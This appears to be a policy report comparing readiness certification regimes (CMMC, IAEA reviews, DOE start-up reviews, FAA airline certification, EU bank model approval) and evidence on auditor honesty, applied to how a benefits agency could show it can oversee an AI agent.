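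It is harder to establish how many small firms have left the market. The department says that CMMC is driving them out, and Giddens's account makes this believable. But a firm can stop bidding because of the certificate, the 110 requirements behind it, or some other trouble with government contracts, and each cause would need a different remedy.

### Too few assessors

About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026). By December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment organisations, and 633 people had qualified as assessors, 290 of them as lead assessors. Another 28 organisations were awaiting approval.

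With a three-year cycle, 80,000 contractors means about 26,700 assessments a year, or 290 for each of the 92 organisations. Each would have to finish more than one every working day. The number of assessors needed is

firms × assessors per team × days per assessment ÷ (years in the cycle × working days per year).

If a team of three spends ten working days on each company, including the report, and works 220 days a year, the programme needs

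80,000 × 3 × 10 ÷ (3 × 220) ≈ 3,600 assessors,

almost six times as many as it had. The team size and the ten days are assumptions. Halving the days to five still leaves a need for about 1,800. Experts interviewed by Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, likewise spoke of thousands of assessors, against around 100 at the time, and expected that more of them would shorten waits and lower fees.

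In March 2026 GAO found that the department had not assessed and documented how it would cope if the private sector supplied too few assessors. Officials had pointed out that they could issue waivers, but GAO answered that waivers would not solve the underlying problem and that frequent ones could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance. The department accepted the recommendation to plan for a shortage of assessors, and four months later it gave the shortage as a reason for the suspension.

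The phased schedule was supposed to give the assessment industry time to grow. But companies train assessors when they expect customers, and the suspension removed the legal requirement that would have brought in most of those customers. If the department restarts the phase in a year or two, the shortage of assessors may be no smaller.

### Responses, surveys and the task force

The department set up a task force on 13 July and gave it 60 days. Its members came from the offices for acquisition, intelligence and legal affairs, among others, and from the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies would not name the members but promised to publish their report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

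By 9 September the department had received more than 1,100 responses, running to over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Davies said more than half of the respondents supported the pause. This does not necessarily mean that most of the firms that would have paid for certification supported it, because respondents chose whether to reply and only 509 of the 997 responses in the internal summaries came from defence suppliers.

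Davies also said that CMMC should become more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Assessments done every three years do become outdated, but the suspension doesn't address this problem in the meantime, because the Level 2 self-assessment that remains in force is also due only every three years.

The Cyber AB, whose role depends on outside assessment, defended it as a private, market-based system and the opposite of bureaucracy. It nevertheless supported changes to reduce duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements. That is a useful admission from an interested party, because it suggests that two accredited assessors could reach different verdicts on the same company. George Mason University has less at stake, and its *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) also argues for outside checks, on the grounds that adversaries still see the supply chain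 as an attractive target and that self-assessment is not equivalent to an independent check. Universities, which do defence research and hold CUI, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts, according to Cummings (2026) in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*.

A summer survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, found that 78.2% of respondents either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* adds that 21.9% had delayed certification or slowed down. Redspin presents the first figure as proof that companies value independent validation. It may be, but it combines companies that paid for a certificate before the pause with those that chose to continue after it, and only the second group is strong evidence of voluntary demand.

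Large contractors pass work to smaller companies and can set their own conditions. In the survey, only 23.3% of large contractors said they were relaxing the certification requirement for subcontractors, while 39.5% had not decided. Among subcontractors, 10.6% said their customers had paused the requirement, and 76.6% had heard nothing. So a small firm may still need an outside certificate to keep its main customer, even though the government no longer asks for one.

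Hive Systems, drawing on a second Federal News Network article, says the task force looked at clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. It also considered giving credit for work done under other cybersecurity frameworks, changing the time allowed for closing certain gaps, and moving to a newer revision of SP 800-171. Lattie told the subcommittee that he and the task force both saw clearer marking as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

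It also discussed restarting the suspended phase in a narrower form. As of late October, these were all options and recommendations, with no new date. At the November hearing, eight days after outside certification was to have begun, the pause was treated as still in force.

### From defence suppliers to AI oversight

The marking problem would probably also arise in any scheme for AI agents. Suppose a funder requires a readiness certificate for "any AI agent that handles claimant data". The rule would cover both the imagined benefits agency's payment agent and a small agent that only sends appointment reminders. The agency would either spend its limited budget preparing both for assessment or keep the reminder agent off its register. A rule limited to agents that can change a payment or close a claim would cover fewer systems, and staff could identify them from the permissions table.

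Liability without proof of harm would also be worth copying. If a benefits agency declares that officers review every reduction in payment, and its managers know that officers review only one in ten, the declaration is false when they sign it. Claimants should not have to lose money before anyone can act. The reviewers would know that the declaration was false, just as somebody knew enough about ILC to go to court. A scheme based on self-declaration would therefore need to protect staff who report false declarations.

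The False Claims Act itself is harder to apply to the benefits agency. A defence supplier asks the government for money, and a false statement about its security can make that request a false claim. The agency is the customer, so when it overstates its readiness to oversee an AI agent, it is paying a vendor rather than requesting payment, and the vendor has little reason to complain. A federal department that funds the benefits could make its payments depend on a readiness statement, which would put the agency in a position more like the supplier's. Whether the Act would then apply to a public agency is a separate legal question. Without a link between the statement and funding, the agency's self-declaration would be much less enforceable than those defence suppliers sign.

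The Department of Defense also has more leverage than a funder of benefits agencies, because it can give the contract to another bidder. Claimants cannot take their claims to another agency, and withholding money from an unready agency would hurt the people it serves.

SP 800-171 is also a fixed list. An assessor can usually find out whether a former employee's account still works, and the answer seldom depends on who is on shift. Oversight capacity includes things that vary, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch or how long it takes to stop an agent at night. A scheme could require these only by specifying the tests and setting pass marks. If accredited assessors interpret 110 written security requirements inconsistently, they would disagree far more about a phrase like "the necessary competence, training and authority".

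An annual affirmation would also work less well for agents than for a supplier's network. If the vendor replaced the model behind the benefits agent, the agency could in good faith reaffirm a reviewer catch rate measured with the old model. The scheme would therefore have to require a new test after such a change.

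## Examination before start-up in nuclear power, aviation and banking

A defence supplier that handles sensitive information can now win a contract on its own declaration. In nuclear power, aviation and banking, an outside body usually has to agree before an organisation begins, and it examines the organisation's people and procedures as well as its equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews countries that want a first reactor. The US Department of Energy requires a readiness review before a nuclear facility starts up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies US airlines, and bank supervisors in the European Union decide whether a bank may use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs.

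### A country before its first reactor

A country that wants nuclear power needs laws, a regulator, trained staff, a site and a suitable electricity grid. The IAEA divides these needs into 19 issues and the work into three phases. The country prepares in Phase 1 to decide whether to go ahead, in Phase 2 to build the plant, and in Phase 3 to operate it. The Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) compares the country's progress with the conditions for completing a phase.

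The country has to request the review, and it assesses itself first. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for Preparing and Conducting an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2017), it writes a report on all 19 issues eight to twelve months before the main visit. People who work on the nuclear programme write the report, though others may review it afterwards. The IAEA checks whether documents support the report's statements and may send two or three experts to help improve it.

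The main team usually has eight to eleven members. They should have at least 15 years' experience, and the IAEA excludes people from the host country and anyone with a conflict of interest. The team sent to Estonia, for example, had six IAEA staff and three outside experts from Brazil and the UK, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reviewers draft their assessments from the documents before the visit, so they can use the interviews to fill gaps.

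A Phase 1 visit lasts seven working days and a Phase 2 visit eleven. The team holds its main interviews as a single group, so in seven days it must cover nearly three issues a day, even before allowing time for the opening and closing meetings. In that time it can learn whether a country has a plan for training reactor staff, but it can't test whether the staff can do the job.

The IAEA describes the review as neither an audit nor an endorsement of the country's self-evaluation, and warns that the result is not a "release stamp". For example, the team can establish that a country has looked for sites and set criteria for choosing one, but site specialists would have to judge in a separate review whether the criteria are good enough. The team therefore issues recommendations and suggestions instead of a certificate, along with good practices that other countries might copy.

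This arrangement probably encourages honesty. A country can't fail the review, so its officials have less reason to hide a gap than in a pass-or-fail examination. They may benefit from admitting one, because the IAEA uses the results to plan its assistance. The country can also limit embarrassment, because it can block publication of the final report by objecting in writing within three months.

But people can easily mistake the review for approval. In World Nuclear News' *Egypt completes IAEA nuclear power infrastructure mission*, the head of Egypt's nuclear plant authority, Amged El-Wakeel, welcomed the fact that the IAEA's assessment "accords with our self-assessment". A newspaper reader might take that agreement as an endorsement, which it isn't necessarily.

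The country is supposed to write an action plan and invite a smaller team back after 18 to 30 months. That team decides whether the country has completed, started or not acted on each recommendation, and makes no new recommendations. The guidelines say that a country requesting a review commits to every step, including the follow-up, but elsewhere they only encourage countries to request the follow-up. The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review* counts 25 main missions and five follow-ups between 2009 and 2020. Some of the 25 were too recent for a follow-up, but the gap is large enough to suggest that other countries postponed or skipped theirs.

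A funder could offer the imagined benefits agency something similar before it looks for a vendor. The agency would first assess its own staffing, records and powers to halt an agent. A few experienced people from other agencies would then spend a week with its staff and list the gaps. This would cost little, and the agency would still have time to hire. But claimants could not treat the list as evidence that the agency can stop an agent at night, because nobody would have watched the agency try to do so.

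### A nuclear facility before start-up

The Department of Energy's readiness reviews take place much later, once the facility is built and staffed. In October 2026 the company Last Energy announced that the department had approved the safety analysis for its pilot reactor in Texas. The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026) describes the readiness review as the last step before the department can authorise start-up. The safety analysis documents how the company will operate the reactor safely, and the readiness review then examines whether the people, procedures and equipment on site are ready to do this.

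The department changed its process in August 2026. Until then, most facilities went through two reviews, one by the contractor that runs the facility and one by the government. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) set out the usual order:

1. The contractor and the department each plan a review, and the official who can authorise start-up approves both plans.
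2. A contractor team reviews the facility. Its members may not assess anything for which they are directly responsible.
3. The contractor plans how to correct the problems, and its managers sign a memorandum certifying that the facility is ready.
4. The department's managers check that claim and recommend that the federal review begin.
5. A federal team carries out its own review.
6. The contractor resolves every problem that would make start-up unsafe, and the official authorises it.

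The memorandum in step 3 stops the contractor from using the federal team to find out what work remains. Some problems may remain open when the managers sign, but the list has to be "manageable" and each problem must have a date by which it will be solved.

The federal team also had to judge whether the contractor's review was adequate. If the contractor's team reported that operators knew an emergency procedure, and federal reviewers then watched the operators get it wrong, the department would learn that the operators needed training and that it should trust the contractor's other findings less.

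The current order, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), normally gives a federal team one week to review documents, one for interviews and observation on site, and one to write its report. The review covers up to 14 areas, including maintenance, fire protection, training and emergency drills. In each area, the team checks whether the facility has enough qualified people and judges their knowledge from examination results, interviews and "direct observation during performance demonstrations". The team may also watch an emergency drill held before the review formally begins.

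Two of the 14 areas concern the department's own office at the site. Federal reviewers examine whether the officials who oversee the contractor are competent and whether the office has adequate systems for that oversight. An AI scheme could include a similar check. If the benefits agency has to report incidents to its funder, an assessor should ask whether anyone at the funder reads the reports and knows enough to act on them.

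The reviewers divide their findings into pre-start and post-start findings. The contractor must resolve pre-start findings before the facility starts. Post-start findings concern longer-term problems, so they may stay open if the contractor has an approved plan for correcting them. At the benefits agency, a technician's inability to withdraw the agent's credentials would be a pre-start finding. An out-of-date training manual for a benefit that the agent does not handle could wait. The division stops a long list of minor faults from obscuring a serious one, although the contractor has an obvious interest in having findings classed as post-start.

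The team's report must conclude whether start-up can proceed safely, and members who disagree can add a minority opinion. If the responsible official approves, the contractor receives a memorandum allowing it to begin. The contractor may also need a start-up plan, under which it increases operations in steps, tests equipment and operators as it does so, and works under extra restrictions and oversight. This resembles the conditional approval under which the benefits agency's agent could at first change only a limited number of payments.

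A facility needs another review after a major modification, a 24-month shutdown, or a shutdown the department ordered for safety reasons. A short stop for routine maintenance does not require one.

### From two reviews to one

The 2026 order requires a review by either the contractor or the department, not both. Before any reactor starts for the first time, the department carries out the review, and the Secretary of Energy or a designee decides whether to approve the start. After a major modification or a long shutdown, a contractor on a department site can review its own facility, and one of its senior officials can approve the restart. This is a first-party assessment, although the department must agree to the plan for the review.

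The Department of Energy had already tried this arrangement on a smaller scale. Its *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025) introduced a single review for facilities under the Office of Nuclear Energy. Hazard categories rank facilities by the harm an accident could do, and Category 1 is the most dangerous. The table compares the department-wide orders of 2024 and 2026.

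| | 2024 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews before start-up | Usually the contractor's, then the department's | One or the other |
| Hazard categories covered | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Shutdown that leads to a new review | 12 months, or up to 18 with approval | 24 months |
| What the contractor submits | A memorandum certifying readiness | A notice that it intends to start, with a review plan |
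| Federal team members with direct responsibility for the facility | Not allowed | Avoided "to the maximum extent possible" |

One review is faster than two, and the department has kept federal reviews for the first start of a reactor, where an outside check probably matters most. In other cases, though, it can no longer compare a contractor's findings with its own, so it is less likely to notice when a contractor's self-assessments are unreliable.

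Some evidence suggests that this matters. ExecutiveGov reports on the systems that contractors at three Department of Energy sites use to find and correct their own problems. Federal field offices at Hanford and Idaho rated these systems "effective", but in a sample of high-priority issues at Hanford, nearly 40% were improperly closed or poorly documented. In eight months, the Idaho contractor reported 15 radiological events that put workers at risk of overexposure.

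Some of the Hanford problems may have been solved properly but recorded badly, and the ratings were not readiness reviews. But under the 2026 order, a contractor that reviews its own facility must resolve its findings through the same kind of system. ExecutiveGov adds that neither the department nor its environmental clean-up office had defined what makes such a system effective. A benefits agency could just as easily call its own oversight effective if the certification scheme set no pass marks.

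### An airline before its first passengers

The FAA certifies a new airline in five phases. The first two cover early meetings and the formal application. Inspectors then read the airline's manuals and training programmes, watch the airline at work, and issue the certificate. They read the manuals before watching the airline at work because there is little point in watching a crew follow a written procedure that breaks the rules.

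Inspectors watch proving flights, in which the airline operates as it would in service but without paying passengers. Dispatchers plan each flight, mechanics release the aircraft, and the crew fly it with inspectors on board. An inspector can introduce a problem, for example by telling the captain that the destination airport has closed, and see how the crew and dispatchers respond. Inspectors might find that each department follows its own manual correctly but that nobody tells the crew about a change of plan.

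An airline with larger aircraft must also give an evacuation demonstration, in which its cabin crew open exits picked by the FAA and get the slides ready within a time limit. The aircraft manufacturer must separately show that a full cabin of passengers can get out in time. Passing that test does not exempt the airline from its own demonstration, which tests the crew rather than the aircraft.

The same division would suit AI agents. A vendor might show that its agent stops within seconds of losing its credentials, but the benefits agency would still need a stop drill to find out whether anyone there knows how to withdraw them. The agency could also hold the equivalent of a proving flight. For a week, reviewers, technicians and the people who answer claimants' calls would work with the agent on invented claims, while an examiner introduced an outage at the vendor or a sudden change in the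 benefit rules. This would show whether the whole office can handle an ordinary day's work, which a seeded-error test or a stop drill would not.

An airline that passes receives a certificate and a document listing the aircraft it may fly and the kinds of operation it may conduct. It cannot add another type of aircraft without further approval. The FAA continues to inspect the airline and can suspend or revoke the certificate.

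### A bank before it uses its own models

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses when borrowers do not repay. Regulators normally assign each kind of loan a risk weight, and riskier loans require more capital. A bank in the EU may instead estimate these risks with its own models if its supervisor gives permission.

Suppose a bank has €1 billion in loans and must hold €8 of capital for every €100 of risk-weighted loans. At a standard weight of 100%, it needs €80 million. If its own model gives an average weight of 60%, it needs only

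€1 billion × 60% × 8% = €48 million.

The bank has freed €32 million. Its borrowers may be safer than average, or its model may be too optimistic, and the bank gains either way until the losses arrive. The supervisor has to work out which is true before the bank reduces its capital.

Article 143 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to get permission before it uses its own credit-risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold. Under Article 144, the supervisor may give permission only if the bank has validated the models, the unit in charge of them is suitably independent, and their ratings play an essential part in how the bank approves loans and manages risk. Article 145 requires the bank to have used broadly similar rating systems internally for several years before it applies.

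Requiring prior use gives the bank a reason to want an accurate model. If the bank also uses the model to decide whom to lend to, it loses money when the model underestimates risk. Errors in a model built only to reduce the bank's required capital would not affect its lending decisions.

Prior use also produces a record against which the bank can validate the model. Suppose a model predicted that 2% of 1,000 borrowers would default in a year, and 35 defaulted instead of 20. If the model were correct and defaults were independent, 35 or more borrowers would default well under 1% of the time. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the validators would have to find out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad. The supervisor can then examine how they reached their conclusion and whether the bank acted on it.

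Permission covers particular models and kinds of loan. The bank needs new permission for a material change to a model but only has to notify the supervisor of smaller changes. If the bank no longer meets the conditions, the supervisor can limit or withdraw its permission, and the bank may have to return to the standard weights.

Supervisory approval of banks' models is the closest precedent for certifying that an institution can oversee AI agents, because the supervisor approves both the models and how the bank governs them. A benefits agency could follow the same steps. For several months, its agent would propose payment changes on real claims while officers decided every case themselves. A unit separate from the team that bought the agent would compare the proposals with the correct outcomes and write a validation report. The agency would then apply for permission to let the agent make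 one kind of change, such as payment increases in a single benefit.

A bank's records show a default because the borrower stops paying, but a benefits agency's records may not show an underpayment, because a claimant whose benefit is €20 too low may never notice. To find such mistakes, the agency would have to work out the correct payment in a random sample of cases, including ones in which the officer and the agent agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

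### The four compared

In the table, the Department of Energy column describes the 2026 order.

| | First reactor (IAEA) | Nuclear start-up (Department of Energy) | New airline (FAA) | Bank's own models (EU supervisors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who first asserts readiness | The country | The contractor | The airline | The bank |
| Who checks | IAEA staff and outside experts | A federal team or the contractor's own | FAA inspectors | The bank's validators, then its supervisor |
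| What they read | A self-evaluation of 19 issues, with supporting documents | Procedures, safety documents, training and drill records | Manuals and training programmes | Model documents, validation reports and records of use |
| What they watch | Very little, since they mostly interview | Staff at work and drills | Proving flights and an evacuation demonstration | Little directly, since they mostly examine past use |
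| What follows | Recommendations | A report, then permission to start | A certificate for listed operations | Permission for particular models |
| What ends or reopens it | Nothing ends it, but a follow-up checks progress | A major modification, a long shutdown or a safety shutdown | Suspension or revocation | A material change or failure to meet the conditions |

All four regimes begin with a claim by the organisation under review, so self-assessment and outside assessment can be stages of one process. Writing the claim forces the organisation to look for its own gaps and gives the assessor something specific to test. The defence department's suspended certification phase would have worked similarly.

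The regimes differ most in the evidence assessors use. Nuclear and airline reviewers watch staff respond to simulated emergencies, because real ones are too rare and dangerous to wait for. Bank supervisors can rely more on records because lending produces results every month. Overseeing an agent involves both routine work and rare emergencies. The agency can learn from a few months of records how often reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, if someone checks the outcomes, but it needs a drill to find out how it would stop the agent at 9 p.m. on a Friday.

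### Agents that change between reviews

The nuclear reviews suit things that change slowly. A contractor should notify the Department of Energy at least 90 days before a readiness review begins, and the review normally takes another three weeks, so the report comes about 111 days after the notice. For an INIR mission, the self-evaluation comes eight to twelve months before the visit and the final report three to four months after it, so the process takes about a year. A country's nuclear law will probably still be the same by then. If a vendor replaces the model behind the benefits agency's agent every three months, either review would end with a report on an agent that the agency no longer uses.

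If a scheme based on the bank rules required a year of prior use with the same model, an agent whose vendor changed the model every three months would never qualify. Dropping the requirement would deprive the scheme of its best source of evidence. It would be better to shorten the period and carry over any evidence that an update does not affect.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They warn that a correct conclusion can become partly misleading within days or weeks as models, the software around them and users' behaviour change. They therefore want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, carry out extra reviews after major changes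 or serious incidents, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

Their proposal concerns developers, but a deploying institution also has some parts that change quickly and others that change slowly. At the benefits agency, a model update would not change who may order a halt or whether the weekend technician can withdraw the agent's credentials. It could change how often the agent makes mistakes, what kind they are and how convincing they look. The agency could therefore keep most of its stop-drill results after an update, but it would have to retest its reviewers.

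A scheme could borrow the banks' distinction between material and smaller changes to decide which updates need a new test. But a bank knows what it has changed in its own models, while an agency may know only what the vendor chooses to tell it. The agency could run the agent on the same 500 old claims before and after each update, and retest its reviewers if the agent's proposals differed on more than ten. This check is crude because it could miss problems that arise only with new kinds of claim, but it would at least catch large changes that the vendor had described as minor.

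These regimes also depend less on stable equipment than they seem to. The Department of Energy uses readiness reviews for experimental reactors, which have little operating history. Reviewers can still check whether the operators know their procedures and how they perform in a drill. But a running reactor keeps the same design until somebody modifies it, and the operator will know when that happens.

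### Requirements without decades of accidents

Aviation and nuclear regulators have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. An evacuation demonstration makes sense because investigators know that passengers can survive a crash and then die in the cabin. Anyone designing a scheme for AI agents has far less evidence, and might set a pass mark of 60 minutes for a stop drill when 20 minutes or three hours would be better.

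A scheme can start with imperfect requirements if it has a way to improve them. The IAEA launched INIR missions in 2009, revised its guidance in 2011 and replaced it in 2017, drawing on feedback from host countries and experts. Every federal readiness report has to record the lessons the team learned. An AI scheme could collect drill results and later incident reports from the institutions it certified, then check whether offices that were slow in drills had worse incidents.

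This would take time. Suppose 100 certified agencies ran their agents for a year without a serious incident. If the true risk were 3% per agency, a result that good would still occur about 5% of the time, because

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048.

A year without a serious incident at 100 agencies would not rule out an annual risk of nearly 3% per agency. That would mean about three serious incidents a year, which could be too many. Smaller mistakes would provide evidence much sooner. A benefits agency changes thousands of payments a month, so it could discover within weeks whether reviewers who did well in a seeded-error test also catch more mistakes in live work. Crashes are too rare for airlines to learn from them that quickly.

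### An authority that can refuse

An outside examination has much less force if nobody can refuse permission. The FAA can keep an airline out of service, and a supervisor can make a bank keep using the standard risk weights, but the IAEA can only make recommendations. Most AI rules, including Article 27 of the EU AI Act, are closer to the IAEA's position.

The legal power to refuse approval is not enough if the authority wants to approve. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which authorises the experimental reactors in its pilot programme, to get at least three running by 4 July 2026. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that the department then revised more than a dozen safety orders and shared them with the companies it was overseeing, but not with the public. The revisions cut over 750 pages, leaving the orders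 at about a third of their previous length.

The department told NPR that removing unnecessary rules would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety". A short rule can be as demanding as a long one, but NPR also found substantive changes, including weaker protection for groundwater and a higher threshold of worker radiation exposure for requiring an official accident investigation. Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, criticised the secrecy because the industry needs public trust to grow. The department has since put the orders on a public website, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

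The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), an independent federal body, told Congress in July that it had not received access to large numbers of the department's draft safety directives and regulations. By then the department had beaten its deadline, and The Vanguard USA reports that a fourth reactor reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, that month. These events show how an authority can come under pressure to approve the projects it is supposed to judge, though they don't prove that a readiness review passed an unready reactor.

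A state government that gave its benefits office a deadline to find an AI vendor would be in much the same position. If the government also decided whether the office was ready, a refusal would mean missing its own deadline. The decision would be safer with a body that had not promised to deploy an agent, though that body would also need staff who understood benefits work.

The consequences of refusal also matter. An airline that is refused cannot carry passengers, and its investors may lose everything they have put in, whereas a refused bank can go on lending with the standard weights. The benefits agency would be more like the bank, because its officers could keep deciding claims while it closed the gaps. Claimants would not lose their payments, as they might if a funder withheld money. But this works only while the agency still employs enough officers, so the examination has to come before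 it moves them to other work.

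## Whether outside assessors find and report failures

An authority can turn down an unready agency only if someone, usually an assessor, notices the problem and reports it. Most of the evidence on whether assessors do this comes from older fields such as pollution control, hospitals and workplace safety.

The evidence addresses three questions: whether the assessor's report is accurate, whether certified organisations perform better than others, and whether certification caused the difference. An accurate report does not necessarily change how the organisation performs. Certified organisations can also perform better because stronger organisations are more likely to apply.

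### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on whether outside assessors report truthfully comes from Gujarat, India. A 1996 court order requires factories there with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as a defence supplier pays its CMMC assessor. The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its right to audit if it filed a false report.

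Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

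- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

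Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

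Under the new system that share fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. But the new system did not end false reporting, as auditors' figures for airborne particles still clustered below the limit more than the colleges' did.

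Plants with the new audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

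However, the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The cuts came from the worst polluters because the regulator was much more likely to punish them severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases at over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of the factories that expected the regulator to act on them. A benefits agency would likewise have little reason to fix the problems a test found if its funder never acted on poor results.

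### What a readiness scheme could copy

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which hints that the pay incentive mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings, and a randomly assigned auditor cannot do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

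Gujarat's regulator has since adopted part of the package. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and it also adopted the predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

A federal department that funds benefits could collect a fixed fee from every agency, choose each agency's assessor by lot, and send a second examiner to repeat one in five of the seeded-error tests with new planted errors. The repeat tests matter most, because without them nobody would know whether the other measures were working.

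One repeat test proves little about an assessor. Suppose the assessor reports that an office caught 41 of 50 planted errors (82%), and the second examiner finds that it caught 35 of 50 (70%). The standard error of that difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 50 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 50) ≈ 8.5 percentage points,

so a gap of 12 points could easily be luck. If the same assessor's results were 12 points too high on average across ten offices, the standard error would be only about 2.7 points and luck would be a poor explanation. With one test in five repeated, the department would need about 50 assessments to get those ten comparisons. The scheme should therefore judge assessors on their averages and avoid punishing anyone over a single office.

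It is even easier to check whether scores cluster at or just above the pass mark. If the pass mark were 40 out of 50 and a third of one assessor's offices scored 40 or 41, the department would have a reason to look more closely, even before repeating any test.

Some features of pollution audits would transfer badly to assessments of institutions. Repeating a test on reviewers is a less reliable check than remeasuring waste water, because reviewers may do better the second time after learning from the first. Choosing assessors at random does little good if only two organisations are qualified. Duflo and colleagues also warn that in their own setting, over a longer period, the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

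### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

Hospitals offer the largest body of evidence on whether approved organisations perform better. A US hospital that treats patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, can have a private body such as the Joint Commission accredit it or have state inspectors survey it. (Accreditation here means approval of the hospital, not of an assessor.)

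Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had state surveys. They used the records of more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over, admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six surgical ones, and adjusted the results for differences in patients' risk. Healthcare Dive and Crist reported these rates:

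| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The difference in readmissions was statistically significant, but the difference in deaths from medical conditions was not. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-surveyed hospitals. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told Crist that accreditation "doesn't seem to do much in terms of improving outcomes".

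The study by Lam and colleagues compared hospitals inspected by two kinds of assessor, so it can't show what inspection itself achieves. That would require a comparison with hospitals that nobody inspects. A federal summary of the study also suggests that the two kinds of assessor may have come to use similar methods.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter little as well. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a competitor, DNV, on 24 outcomes. Only one, deaths from heart failure, differed significantly. Even if the two groups were identical, 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 1.2 significant differences (24 × 0.05), so a single one is about what we would expect by chance.

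Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He counted 135 of 170 earlier studies as favourable to accreditation and four as negative. His first point is fair, since checking fire doors, for example, is not meant to reduce deaths from pneumonia. The count is less persuasive, because it gives weak and strong studies the same weight, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results.

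A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), found 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a positive effect and five reported none. Some of the favourable studies found fewer deaths at hospitals that met many of an accreditor's standards than at hospitals that met few. This finding is a reason to publish detailed results along with a certificate. If a funder sees only that two agencies passed, it cannot tell that one caught 96% of planted errors and the other barely passed.

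Medicare also checks the accreditors, using a method similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. State inspectors survey a sample of accredited hospitals soon after the accreditor's visit, and federal officials compare the serious deficiencies that each team found. A deficiency that only the state team reports counts against the accreditor. Officials treat the state team's findings as correct, though they may not be, and a hospital can change between the two visits. Still, the comparison gives the public a regular estimate of what the certifiers miss, which most certification schemes lack.

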